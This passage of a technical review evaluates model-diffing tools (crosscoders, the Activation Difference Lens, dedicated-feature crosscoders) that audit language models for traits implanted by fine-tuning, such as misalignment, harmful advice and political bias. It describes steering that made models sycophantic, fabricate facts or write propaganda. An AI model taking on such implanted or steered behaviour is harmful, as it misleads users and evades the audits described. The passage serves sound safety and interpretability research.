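Researchers can also detect traits like these without a dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) used a method they call the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). They took the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the activation difference at each position. They looked at which words the model associates with the average difference, and steered the model with it. Averaging cancels much of what varies from text to text and leaves the constant part of the change, which can stand out even if it carries little variance.

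A language model acting as an investigator used the ADL results and up to five test prompts to identify the general aim of fine-tuning in 91% of 33 test models. Without the ADL results, an investigator did so in 39%, even with 50 prompts. Kassem and colleagues compared the Delta-Crosscoder with ADL by asking another language model to infer each trait from a latent's top texts and steered answers. The two methods scored about the same on harmful advice and false facts, and both had perfect scores on the word game, but ADL did better on the cat preference. The two sets of scores came from different graders and procedures, so small differences between them mean little.

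One claimed advantage of the Delta-Crosscoder is that it doesn't need an investigator to question the model. But with ADL, the investigator identified the general aim in 82% of cases even when it couldn't ask the model any questions, and ADL doesn't require training a crosscoder on 200 million tokens. The main reason to prefer the Delta-Crosscoder would be its separate latents, such as the pair for misalignment and refusal, which a single average difference would mix together.

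The success of such a simple method also suggests that these test models are unusually easy. When the ADL researchers mixed ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data, the trace largely disappeared. With equal amounts of each, the investigators could no longer reliably identify more than the general topic. Chat-tuning left little or no trace even without this mixing. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, instead compared the scores that the two models give to possible next tokens. On models diluted with pretraining text, they found more relevant words than ADL at every mixture they tried, up to two parts pretraining text to one part fine-tuning text. Neither they nor Kassem and colleagues tested the Delta-Crosscoder on diluted models, so it is unknown whether it would work there.

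As of early October 2026, no one seems to have published an independent replication of the Delta-Crosscoder results. A standard crosscoder may sometimes be enough. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) reports that standard crosscoders raised correct tool use by an average of 32.9 percentage points in one of two compared models, across 12 runs. That behaviour came from reinforcement learning and may have left a larger trace in the activations than the ten traits above.

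### False alarms

A method that emphasises small differences could also emphasise unimportant ones. If fine-tuning made all of a model's activations 10% larger, the difference would have 1% of the original variance (0.1² = 0.01), as much as the trait in the earlier example. Rescaling the activations would remove this uniform change, but not harmless changes in style or topic.

Kassem and colleagues tested for false alarms by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative norms of the non-shared latents, with the second copy in the numerator, stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of the latents passed the steering test. But this is an easy test, because identical models produce identical activations and the delta loss has no difference to amplify. A harder test would compare two copies fine-tuned on the same harmless text in different orders.

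The latents found in real comparisons were not exclusive by the usual standards either. In the run without fine-tuning text, the most extreme latent had a reported relative norm of 52.5, presumably a percentage (0.525), which would mean that its decoder vector was about 11% longer in the fine-tuned model than in the base model. In the comparison of identical copies, the largest difference was about 3%. An analyst using a cutoff of 0.8 or 0.95 would have discarded the latent at 0.525. This could also help explain why Minder and colleagues found no exclusive BatchTopK latents in their two narrow comparisons.

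Ranking by relative norm may also overlook important latents. The cosine similarities between latents' decoder vectors in the two models were centred near 0.2. At that similarity, the difference between two vectors of length 1 has length √(2 − 0.4) ≈ 1.26. Such a latent could account for much of the activation difference and still have a relative norm of exactly 0.5. Ranking latents by the length of vᴮ − vᴬ, multiplied by their typical activation, would fit the delta loss better.

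The paper reports a false-positive rate of 0%, but it uses the term for misses, meaning test models on which a method found no working latent. According to the paper, in most cases only the highest-ranked of the three selected latents had a systematic effect, so an analyst who trusted all three would usually have been wrong about two. Steering revealed this, and it should be part of the method whenever the difference in norms is this small.

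### Models without a common activation space

Like a difference-only autoencoder, the delta loss works only if the models have the same width and store most concepts in the same directions. Suppose two separately trained models, A and B, store the same concept as (1, 0) and (0, 1). The difference is (−1, 1), which has a squared length of 2. Since shared latents cannot lower the delta loss, training would push this concept into the non-shared group, along with most of what the two models have in common.

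*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise describes dictionaries trained on activation differences as a tool for comparing models of the same architecture, such as a base model and its instruction-tuned version or several checkpoints from one training run. Researchers could try to extend the Delta-Crosscoder beyond such pairs by fitting a linear map from A's activations to B's and subtracting the mapped activations from B's. But every error in the map would then look like a difference between the models. With a signal of 1%, even a map that explained 95% of the variance would leave five times as much error as signal.

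## Latents reserved for each model: the dedicated-feature crosscoder on synthetic data

The Delta-Crosscoder subtracts one model's activations from the other's, which makes little sense for two models that were trained separately. Jiralerspong and Bricken wanted a crosscoder that is sensitive to differences and also works for such pairs. Their dedicated-feature crosscoder (DFC), published in February 2026, divides the dictionary into A-only, B-only and shared latents before training. An A-only latent has no connection to model B. In a crosscoder with designated shared latents, by contrast, training determines which of the other latents become exclusive.

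In Anthropic's post *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), Jiralerspong and Bricken explain the design to a general audience. They compare a standard crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary that gives a translation for every word. It might translate the French "dépaysement", the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation", and readers would not notice that English has no equivalent word. A DFC is like a dictionary with separate sections for words that exist in only one language.

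### What each kind of latent reads and writes

The three kinds of latent compute their activations from different inputs:

A-only: fᵢ = σ(eᵢᴬ · xᴬ + bᵢ)

B-only: fᵢ = σ(eᵢᴮ · xᴮ + bᵢ)

shared: fᵢ = σ(½ (eᵢᴬ · xᴬ + eᵢᴮ · xᴮ) + bᵢ)

Here σ is BatchTopK. Model A's reconstruction uses the A-only and shared latents, and model B's uses the B-only and shared latents:

x̂ᴬ = cᴬ + Σ_{i in A-only} fᵢ vᵢᴬ + Σ_{i in shared} fᵢ vᵢᴬ

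x̂ᴮ = cᴮ + Σ_{i in B-only} fᵢ vᵢᴮ + Σ_{i in shared} fᵢ vᵢᴮ

loss = ‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + α · auxiliary loss

The auxiliary loss, with α = 0.03, is the AuxK loss that brings dead latents back into use. An A-only latent is exclusive because its decoder vector for model B is fixed at zero. No term in the loss rewards or penalises exclusivity.

Training adjusts a latent according to how the reconstruction error changes with its activation. For an A-only latent and a shared latent, these gradients are

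A-only: −2 (xᴬ − x̂ᴬ) · vᵢᴬ

shared: −2 [(xᴬ − x̂ᴬ) · vᵢᴬ + (xᴮ − x̂ᴮ) · vᵢᴮ]

In a standard crosscoder, every latent receives gradients from both models' reconstruction errors. An error in reconstructing model B can therefore give any latent a nonzero decoder vector for B, even if the latent mainly describes model A. In a dedicated-feature crosscoder (DFC), that error does not affect the latents reserved for A.

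In an invented example, two models of width 2 have activations xᴬ = (2, 1) and xᴮ = (0.5, 3), and the crosscoder has one latent of each kind. The A-only latent has the direction (0, 1), the B-only latent has the direction (1, 0), and the shared latent has the direction (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B. Each encoder vector equals the matching decoder vector, and the offsets are zero.

| Latent | Input from A | Input from B | Activation | Adds to A | Adds to B |
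|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-only | 1 | – | 1 | (0, 1) | – |
| B-only | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | (0.5, 0) |
| Shared | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | (2.5, 0) | (0, 2.5) |

The reconstructions are (2.5, 1) for A and (0.5, 2.5) for B. Both exclusive latents are exactly right because each had to fit only one model. The shared latent's activation is 0.5 too high for A and 0.5 too low for B. The gradients from these two errors cancel, so the activation stays at 2.5.

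In a DFC, only the shared latents take input from both models. Only model A can activate an A-only latent, so developers can monitor a deployed model for its exclusive latents without running the other model. With a standard crosscoder, they would have to run both. The activation of a shared latent still doesn't show what each model contributed.

In a standard crosscoder, training determines a latent's relative decoder norm, so a value such as 0.96 is a measurement. In a DFC, the fixed zero gives every A-only latent a relative norm of exactly 1, even if the latent represents a concept that model B also has. The norm therefore cannot be used to detect this mistake.

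### A synthetic pair of models

To find out how often such mistakes happen, Jiralerspong and Bricken needed models whose concepts they knew, so they generated 2,048 random unit vectors in a 256-dimensional space, each representing one concept. Of these, 51 existed only in model A, 51 only in model B, and the other 1,946 in both.

For each pair of activations, Jiralerspong and Bricken drew a small set of active concepts and gave each a random strength between 0 and 1. Some concepts were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. Model A's activation was the sum of its active concepts' directions, weighted by strength, plus a little noise. They built Model B's activation from the same concepts and strengths, but first passed every direction through a random affine map, which multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant vector. The same concept therefore has unrelated directions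 in the two models, as one would expect after separate training.

The paper gives the average number of active concepts as 5 in one place and 1% of the total, or about 20, in another. Even at 5, an average concept would be active in about 2 million of the 800 million training pairs, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain why a crosscoder misses an exclusive concept.

A latent counts as recovering a concept if its decoder vector in the relevant model has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's true direction. Two random directions in 256 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.06 in absolute value, so a chance match is practically impossible. A latent halfway between two perpendicular concepts has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with each, so it recovers neither.

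Jiralerspong and Bricken compared the DFC with a standard crosscoder and with the design of Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, which designates some latents as shared. They designated 10% of the dictionary this way. Because BatchTopK has no sparsity penalty to reduce, they let more of the designated latents be active at once. They tried 1.5, 2, 3 and 4 times the usual number and chose 2 times, which recovered the most concepts. For this design and the standard crosscoder, they counted a latent as exclusive to one model if its relative norm was above 0.8 or below 0.2.

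### Recall, false positives and learning order

Recall is the share of the truly exclusive concepts that a crosscoder recovers. The DFC had higher recall than both alternatives, averaged over five training runs with different random seeds. The advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which Jiralerspong and Bricken consider the most realistic case. The paper plots the recall rates but doesn't give the numbers.

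The DFC also usually had more false positives. Some of the latents it labelled exclusive represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept.

| | Standard crosscoder | Designated shared latents | DFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a latent becomes exclusive | Relative norm after training | Relative norm after training | Fixed before training |
| Recall of exclusive concepts | Lower | Lower | Highest, especially in small dictionaries |
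| False positives | Usually fewer | Usually fewer | Usually more |
| Delay in learning exclusive concepts | Longer | Longer | Shorter |

The dictionaries used to compare learning order had 2,048 latents, one for each concept. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shorter in the DFC.

Gradient sizes may explain why the DFC does not remove the delay entirely. Early in training, a latent that fits a shared concept gets about twice the gradient of an equally good exclusive latent because it improves two reconstructions. Reserving dictionary entries doesn't change this. The paper describes only one limit on the number of active latents for the whole DFC, so A-only latents apparently still compete with shared ones to be active. Separate limits, like those of the Delta-Crosscoder, might shorten the delay further.

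The comparison is not entirely fair to designated shared latents, because their decoder vectors are tied while shared concepts have unrelated directions in the two models, as in the comparison of the dense and MoE models. A designated latent halfway between two nearly perpendicular directions would miss the 0.8 cutoff in both models. Tying only the vectors' lengths would have been a better baseline.

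### Choosing the size of the reserved sets

Before training a DFC, researchers have to choose how many latents to reserve for each model. The right number is 51 in the synthetic test, but no one knows it for real models.

Suppose a dictionary of 2,048 latents reserves 5% of them, or 102, for each model. If each of a model's 51 exclusive concepts takes one reserved latent, 51 are left over. These could die, but the auxiliary loss works against that. They could also duplicate or subdivide the exclusive concepts, which would lengthen the list of exclusive latents without adding errors to it.

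The remaining possibility is that they represent shared concepts, and the training loss gives them a good reason to. The shared set has 2,048 − 204 = 1,844 latents for 1,946 shared concepts, so 102 shared concepts have no latent. That is exactly the number of surplus reserved latents. If the concepts are equally common, two arrangements reduce the error by the same amount:

- The surplus latents of both models represent the same 51 shared concepts. Each of these concepts then appears in both exclusive lists, where an analyst may notice the duplication.
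- Model A's surplus latents represent 51 of the shared concepts and model B's represent the other 51. No concept appears twice, so each looks like a real difference between the models.

If the researchers reserve only 25 latents for each model, at most 25 of its 51 exclusive concepts can each have a reserved latent, which limits recall from the reserved lists to 49%. The shared set can represent the other 26 concepts per model, because its 1,998 latents are enough for the 1,946 shared concepts and the 52 remaining exclusive ones. As in a standard crosscoder, a shared latent can have a decoder vector close to zero for one model. An analyst could find such latents by their relative norms, but would miss them by reading only the reserved lists. In a smaller dictionary, these exclusive concepts would have to compete with shared ones for latents, which is the problem the DFC was designed to avoid.

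| Reserved latents per model | Exclusive concepts that fit | Surplus latents | Surplus as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 of 51 | 0 | 0% |
| 51 | 51 of 51 | 0 | 0% |
| 102 | 51 of 51 | 51 | 50% |
| 204 | 51 of 51 | 153 | 75% |

Reserving the same number of latents for each model is also a problem when the models have different numbers of exclusive concepts. If model A had 90 and model B had 12, reserving 51 latents for each would leave A with 39 too few and B with 39 too many. The number of reserved latents would not reveal this imbalance, because the researchers chose it. In a standard crosscoder, the number of exclusive latents for each model is at least a result of training, even if mirror latents can distort it.

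Crosscoders trained on real models show signs of having surplus reserved latents. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's comparison of Llama and Qwen, 21% of the latents reserved for Llama were dead, compared with 5% of the whole dictionary, and both reserved sets contained latents for general topics such as hacking and violence.

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* applied the three-way split to blocks of latents. Without the split, a single block had often combined an A-only concept with a B-only concept. Reserving blocks for each model made this much rarer on synthetic data. The paper then compared two image models, DINOv3 and CLIP, using 4,096 shared blocks and 2,048 reserved for each model. Half of the dictionary was therefore reserved, but only one block in the whole dictionary was dead.

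To see where each model's content had gone, the paper matched the crosscoder's blocks to those of dictionaries trained separately on each model, based on how closely the blocks' activity was correlated.

| | DINO's own dictionary | CLIP's own dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks with a match in the crosscoder | 82% | 53% |
| Matches in the shared set | 26% | 62% |
| Matches in the DINO-only set | 73% | 5% |
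| Matches in the CLIP-only set | 1% | 33% |

Almost three quarters of DINO's matches were in the DINO-only set. But when the paper matched the two models' own dictionaries directly, it found few blocks private to one model. If that is right, many DINO-only blocks probably represent content that CLIP has too. The 5% of CLIP's matches that were in the DINO-only set also suggest this, because in those matches a block that reads only DINO was active together with a block from CLIP's own dictionary. The paper does not determine whether CLIP's content is a subset of DINO's or just harder to recover.

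*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* varied the share of the dictionary reserved for each model. It compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version that reinforcement learning had taught to call external tools. Replacing the trained model's activations with a DFC's reconstruction made its tool calls correct more often. Without an extra penalty on the reserved latents, the average gain over six runs was 28 percentage points with 3% reserved for each model, and 35 points with either 5% or 10%. This suggests that 3% may have been too little, but the runs varied widely, with individual gains at 10% ranging from 14 to 64 points.

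### Recall over precision

Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false positives because they see the DFC as a screening tool for safety audits. A dangerous difference may reach the public if an audit misses it, while a false positive only takes time to check. They propose that auditors test candidates afterwards, for example by steering. Anthropic also warns that one comparison can produce thousands of candidates, only a small fraction of which may matter.

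Some false positives are easier to spot than others. A latent that matches no concept is likely to activate on unrelated texts, and a language model probably won't be able to describe it, so auditors can discard it easily. A shared concept in the A-only set is harder to spot because it has a clear meaning, and steering with it may well change what model A writes. To catch this mistake, auditors would have to find the corresponding direction in model B and show that it has the same effect there. A DFC doesn't provide this direction, because A-only latents have no decoder vector for B.

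High recall also helps only if auditors can get through the list. If they have 102 candidates, of which 51 are truly exclusive, and time to test 51 chosen at random, they will find 25 or 26 exclusive concepts on average. A perfectly accurate list of 25 would have given them almost as many with about half as many tests. With a standard crosscoder, auditors can begin with the latents that have the most extreme relative norms. In a DFC, all reserved latents tie on that measure, so auditors need another way to rank them, such as how relevant their descriptions are to safety.

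The argument for recall still seems right when missing a difference would be serious and testing is largely automated. It is weaker for a researcher who wants to count the differences or know whether a particular one is real.

### How far the synthetic data favour the design

In the synthetic data, a concept is either absent from one model or present in both with the same strength on the same tokens. These are the cases that the DFC's sets can represent. In real models, a concept might also have strength 1 in one model and 0.3 in the other, or appear in both but on different tokens. Repeating Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' synthetic test of timing with a DFC would show how many of its reserved latents represent differences in timing rather than missing concepts.

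The benchmark is still difficult in some respects, because exclusive concepts are rare and follow the same frequency rules as shared ones, and the dictionary can be too small. Its results are good evidence that reserved latents help a crosscoder find content that is truly absent from the other model, but much weaker evidence about whether an A-only latent in a real comparison represents such content.

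Differences in timing may matter most when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other. In preliminary experiments on such pairs, Jiralerspong and Bricken found mirror latents, as Mishra-Sharma et al. and Aranguri had. They report that the method can perform poorly on these pairs but did not investigate why.

In the earlier 100-token example, a DFC can represent the most readable solution, with one shared and two exclusive latents, but the A-only and B-only lists then contain two latents with the same meaning. This suggests that mirror latents would appear even if training worked perfectly. The tied crosscoder would group all three latents, so the analyst could see that they belong together, but the DFC does not link them. A fine-tuned model probably also has few entirely new concepts, so a reserved set of a given size would contain more surplus latents.

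The tool-use study shows that a DFC can still be useful for such a pair. Steering the trained model with one of its reserved latents raised correct tool use by 65 percentage points. The best single latent from a standard crosscoder raised it by 47.5 points, and the standard crosscoder needed 33 latents to reach its maximum of 70. But each figure is the best of several settings on only 40 prompts, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two single-latent results overlap considerably (48 to 82 points for the DFC and 27 to 68 for the standard crosscoder).

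However, the reserved latents did not contain the whole ability. Replacing the base model's activations with a DFC's reconstruction raised the base model's rate of choosing the correct tool from zero to an average of 6.1%. Latents reserved for the trained model cannot contribute to the base model's reconstruction, so most of this gain probably came through the shared latents. If the DFC computed its latent values from both models' activations, the shared latents could have carried information from the trained model into that reconstruction.

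The study also added a penalty on the reserved latents' activations. With 5% of the dictionary reserved for each model, the trained model's average gain fell from 34.8 to 25.8 points, though one poor run accounts for much of the drop. The paper concludes that the reserved set concentrates the strongest model-specific content but does not isolate all of it.

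## Models from different families: Llama and Qwen, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek

After the synthetic tests, Jiralerspong and Bricken applied the dedicated-feature crosscoder (DFC) to two pairs of language models from different developers: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Jiralerspong and Bricken present this as the first use of crosscoders across architectures, although an earlier study had compared models of different sizes. Nobody has a list of the concepts exclusive to each of these models, so researchers cannot measure recall as they did on synthetic data. The evidence must instead come from steering, repeated training runs and a second method of translating between the models.

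### Matching tokens, scales and layers

A crosscoder needs pairs of activations from the same piece of text. A base model and its fine-tuned version normally split text into the same tokens, but models from different families don't. One model may treat "1989" as a single token, while another splits it into "198" and "9". After that, tokens at the same position in the two sequences belong to different words.

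Jiralerspong and Bricken align the two token sequences from left to right:

1. Skip whitespace and special tokens in both sequences.
2. Compare the text of the next token in each model. If it matches, pair the two activations and move on.
3. If it doesn't match, add the next token to whichever piece of text is shorter and compare again, until the two pieces match.
4. Pair the activations of the last token in each piece.

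For "1989", the algorithm first compares "1989" with "198". Because "198" is shorter, the algorithm adds the next token, "9", and the two strings match. It then pairs the activation on "1989" with the one on "9" and drops the one on "198". Using the last token is sensible because these models read from left to right, so the second model's activation can reflect the whole number only at "9".

Sometimes the algorithm has to extend both pieces. If one model splits "unbelievable" into "un" and "believable" and the other splits it into "unbeliev" and "able", the algorithm extends first one side and then the other, and then pairs "believable" with "able".

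In a test on 1,000 texts, the algorithm aligned 992 for Llama and Qwen and 991 for GPT-OSS and DeepSeek. When it finds no match, it keeps the pairs up to that point and discards the rest of the text. Most failures were chat transcripts, many of them containing curly quotation marks, emoji or other unusual characters. The success rate of about 99% measures only whether the text matched, not whether the paired activations represent the same content.

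Skipping special tokens also prevents the crosscoder from learning what the models store there. This matters because many of Gemma's chat-only latents were active mainly on template tokens, some of which are special tokens.

Differences in width need no further work, since each model has its own encoder and decoder matrices. Differences in scale do. If one model's activations were ten times as long as the other's, its squared errors would be about 100 times as large, and training would mostly ignore the other model. Jiralerspong and Bricken multiply each model's activations by a constant so that their median length is

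√((d_A + d_B) / 2)

For DeepSeek and GPT-OSS, with widths of 4,096 and 2,880, this gives about 59 for both models. Their decoder vectors then have roughly comparable lengths, which the relative decoder norm requires.

A few activations are still far longer than the median. Some of Qwen's are up to ten times as long, especially on the first token of a text. Because the loss uses squared errors, a few such activations could dominate a batch. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore leave out any activation more than twice as long as the batch's median, so the dictionary does not cover what the models compute at those positions.

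The last choice is which layers to compare. Both comparisons used middle layers, which in the second pair were layer 12 of GPT-OSS and layer 16 of DeepSeek. But two models may represent the same concept at different depths. If Llama represented sarcasm by its middle layer but Qwen didn't until three layers past its own, the crosscoder could find a Llama-only latent for sarcasm even though both models represent it. Repeating the comparison at several layers would reveal such cases.

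### Translating persona vectors

The reserved latents would mean little if the shared latents did not match up the content that the models have in common. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the match with persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits and are found without a crosscoder. They translated three of Llama's persona vectors, for evil, hallucinating and sycophantic behaviour, into vectors for Qwen.

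The translation uses the ten shared latents whose Llama decoder vectors are most similar to the persona vector pᴬ. It averages the same latents' Qwen decoder vectors, weighted by that similarity:

wᵢ = cos(vᵢᴬ, pᴬ)

pᴮ = Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢᴮ / Σᵢ wᵢ

With two latents and similarities of 0.4 and 0.2, the result would be two thirds of the first latent's Qwen vector plus one third of the second's. A final step rescales pᴮ to the length of the original persona vector.

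None of the 131,072 latents was close to a persona vector on its own. The highest cosine similarity was 0.38 for sycophancy, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for hallucination, so the translation had to combine several latents. Steering Qwen with the translated vectors had effects similar to steering Llama with the originals. The sycophancy vector made both models flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made both make up Nobel Prize winners. The evil vector made Llama write dark, nihilistic answers and made Qwen write manipulative ones.

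These are individual responses, with no success rate over many prompts and no comparison with vectors built from ten random shared latents. The ten latents for evil included ones for torture, manipulation and fraud, so the evil result mainly confirms that those latents mean the same thing in both models. The latents for hallucination responded to things like formal writing, corporate language and numbered lists, which have no obvious connection with making things up. A random control would be particularly useful there, since Qwen might also invent facts when steered in an unrelated direction.

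The translation uses only shared latents, so it is evidence that those latents are aligned between the two models. It cannot show that a reserved latent has no counterpart in the other model.

### Comparison with a standard crosscoder

For Llama and Qwen, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a DFC with 131,072 latents and reserved 5% of them, or 6,553, for each model. The training data were 100 million aligned pairs of activations, half from web pages and half from chatbot conversations. They also trained a standard crosscoder with the same settings.

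| | Standard crosscoder | DFC |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| Dead latents | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| Average detection score | 87.77% | 87.78% |

The detection score measures how well a written description fits a latent. Claude 4.1 Opus reads the description and 20 texts, ten that strongly activate the latent and ten random ones. The score is the share of texts it classifies correctly, so guessing would give about 50%. Jiralerspong and Bricken call a latent interpretable if it scores at least 80%.

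Reserving latents therefore doesn't seem to worsen reconstruction or interpretability. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* supports this with more runs, in which 36 DFCs and 12 standard crosscoders had the same average training error. But a dictionary could do equally well on these measures even if all its reserved latents represented shared concepts.

### The exclusivity score

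To measure exclusivity on real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken use a translation method that does not depend on the crosscoder. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained a direct map from one model's activations to another's and a second map in the opposite direction:

T(xᴬ) = W xᴬ + b

U(xᴮ) = W′ xᴮ + b′

The loss penalises errors in each translation and, with a weight α, errors after a round trip:

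loss = ‖T(xᴬ) − xᴮ‖² + ‖U(xᴮ) − xᴬ‖² + α (‖U(T(xᴬ)) − xᴬ‖² + ‖T(U(xᴮ)) − xᴮ‖²)

Unlike a crosscoder, these maps have no dictionary and no sparse code. Each is one matrix and one constant vector.

To score a Llama latent, Jiralerspong and Bricken translate its decoder vector into Qwen's activation space. They steer Llama with the original vector and Qwen with the translated one, using three open-ended prompts such as "Tell me something" and strengths from 0 to 10. Claude 4.1 Opus then rates how similar the two changes in behaviour are, from 1 for completely different to 5 for nearly identical. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, so 5 means the effect did not carry over at all. The researchers checked 25 of the ratings by hand.

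They drew 500 exclusive latents per model from each dictionary, and also sampled shared latents. They picked the DFC's exclusive latents at random from the reserved ones, and for the standard crosscoder they took the 500 with the most extreme relative decoder norms for each model. They then removed any latents that were dead, hard to interpret or without a clear steering effect.

The DFC's latents had scores concentrated at 5. The standard crosscoder's latents formed two groups, with far more at 1, where the steering effect carries over almost completely. For shared latents, the two designs had nearly identical distributions. The comparison favours the DFC, and the selection of latents does not explain this, since those tested from the standard crosscoder were its most extreme candidates.

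But those candidates were not very extreme. With Llama in the numerator, the 500 latents most skewed towards Llama had an average relative norm of 0.888, and the 500 most skewed towards Qwen averaged 0.165. A latent at the Llama group's average still has a Qwen vector about 13% as long as its Llama vector. Chaudhari and colleagues likewise found no clear clusters of exclusive latents in their separately trained pair. Relative norm seems a weaker guide for separately trained models than it was for Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model.

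### Why a translation can fail

A score of 5 could mean that the other model lacks the concept, or that the map translated it badly. Chen and colleagues' results show that bad translation is a real possibility. They tested only models from the same family, which should be easier to match than Llama and Qwen, and chose the layers whose activations were most correlated. Even so, when they ran the first part of Gemma 2 2B, translated its activations and finished the computation in Gemma 2 9B, the next-token loss was 39% higher than for Gemma 2 9B alone. They also translated steering vectors that make a model answer in another language, which worked well for some languages and poorly for others, even though the larger model had its own direction for each language.

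Superposition makes some failures unavoidable. For example, model A might have two dimensions and model B three, with both representing the concepts P, Q and R.

| Concept | Direction in A | Direction in B | Where the map sends A's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Q | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| R | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |

In A, the direction for R is 0.6 times P plus 0.8 times Q. Any matrix that translates P and Q correctly must turn R into the same mixture of B's directions for P and Q, which is perpendicular to B's direction for R. Steering B with the result would bring up P and Q, and the latent for R would look highly exclusive even though both models have the concept. Real models have thousands of dimensions but probably many more concepts, so the same problem arises when mapping between them. Training on squared error also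 favors concepts that account for a lot of variance, so rare concepts are the most likely to be translated badly.

The constant b may cause another error. A decoder vector is a direction to add to an activation, so only the matrix W should apply to it. Chen and colleagues leave out b when they translate decoder vectors, but Jiralerspong and Bricken's formula adds it. If their code follows the formula, every translated vector contains the same extra component, which could steer the target model in the same way whatever the latent represents.

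Their published examples fit this explanation. At high strengths, steering with translated latents for floating islands, question-and-answer dialogue and legal language all made Qwen write repetitive sentences about "the user". Steering too strongly in any direction might do the same, so the examples aren't conclusive. The extra component would affect latents from both designs, so the comparison between the DFC and the standard crosscoder is more trustworthy than any individual score of 5.

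Some of the highest scores are hard to believe. A random sample of Qwen-only latents with a score of 5 included latents for the Django web framework, software installation on Ubuntu and leap-year calculations. The corresponding Llama sample included latents for hiking trails and severe winter weather. These subjects are common in web text, so both models probably represent them. Jiralerspong and Bricken treat the score as a proxy and list the quality of the map among its limitations.

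A stronger test would be to look for the concept directly in the other model. Researchers could train a simple classifier on Llama's activations to recognise the texts that activate Qwen's Django latent, then steer Llama with the classifier's direction. If Llama started writing about Django, the latent would not be exclusive to Qwen in any useful sense, even if the map had translated it badly.

### What reappeared in other training runs

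Jiralerspong and Bricken also looked for politically relevant latents in each dictionary. They trained one DFC with 1% of the dictionary reserved for each model, one with 3%, and three with 5% that differed only in their random seed. They trained the standard crosscoder only once.

| Latent | Exclusive to | Standard | DFC, 1% | DFC, 3% | DFC, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party alignment | Qwen | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
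| Hong Kong's political status | Qwen | No | No | No | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan's relations with China | Qwen | No | No | No | 2 of 3 |
| China's lending to poorer countries | Qwen | No | No | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| American exceptionalism | Llama | No | Yes | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| American political discourse | Llama | Yes | No | No | 0 of 3 |

Five narrower latents, including ones for the origins of COVID-19 and the history of Native Americans, each appeared in only one of the 5% runs. The broad latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party is the most stable result.

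Anthropic reports that this latent reappeared in all five runs and the American exceptionalism latent in four. The runs used three different partition sizes, so they are not five repetitions of the same experiment. Among the three runs with a 5% partition, the American exceptionalism latent appeared in two.

That variation also limits the comparison with the standard design. A DFC can miss the American exceptionalism feature because of its random seed, so the feature's absence from one standard crosscoder is weak evidence that the standard design is worse. Fewer of the narrow Chinese topics appeared in the smaller partitions, as one would expect if they had too little room, but each size was run only once, so the seed could also explain the difference. Running several seeds for every design and size would separate the effect of the seed from those of design and size.

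The matches rest on a loose reading of the latents' descriptions. In one 5% run, the latent that counted as Communist Party alignment responded to authoritarian governments in general, particularly communist ones. In the 3% run, a latent for persuasive claims about American politics and achievements counted as American exceptionalism, but the standard crosscoder's latent for partisan American rhetoric was put in a separate category. Steering every candidate with the same prompts would show whether these latents have the same effects.

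Whether an analyst finds a latent also depends on how far down the list they read. The standard crosscoder's Communist Party latent ranked 1,898th by relative norm, and its American politics latent ranked 6,063rd. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that an analyst who stopped after 1,310 latents, the number reserved for each model in the 1% DFC, would have missed both. Reading 6,553, the number the 5% DFC reserves, would have been enough to find them.

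### Steering the political latents

A latent's description summarizes the texts that activate it, and may not reveal how the latent affects the model's answers. The automatic description of Qwen's alignment latent mentions human rights issues, political dissent and the persecution of activists. Steering the latent showed its effect more clearly. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about the Tiananmen Square protests. With positive steering, it produced text defending the Chinese government, and with negative steering, it gave a more factual account.

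Jiralerspong and Bricken repeated this with 30 prompts on politically sensitive subjects and had Claude 4.1 Opus rate the answers. Positive steering moved Qwen's answers towards the Chinese government's positions and negative steering moved them away, while the text stayed coherent. Positive steering with the American exceptionalism latent increased Llama's claims of American superiority on 30 prompts about the United States, but negative steering had no interpretable effect.

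Two controls tested how specific the latents were. In the first, the researchers steered each latent in the other model, where it had almost no effect. But a reserved latent has no decoder vector for the other model, so they presumably steered with a translation from the stitching map. If so, a bad translation could explain the weak effect, and Llama may still have its own direction that would change its answers about China.

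The second control used questions about other countries. When asked about controversies elsewhere, the steered Qwen brought up the Communist Party, and when asked to describe China, India or Italy, the steered Llama wrote about the United States. This suggests that the latents are each tied to one country rather than to propaganda or national pride in general. But the Llama examples needed strengths of 4 to 10 times the latent's highest natural activation, and some became very repetitive. At those strengths, the steering may simply have replaced the subject of the answer.

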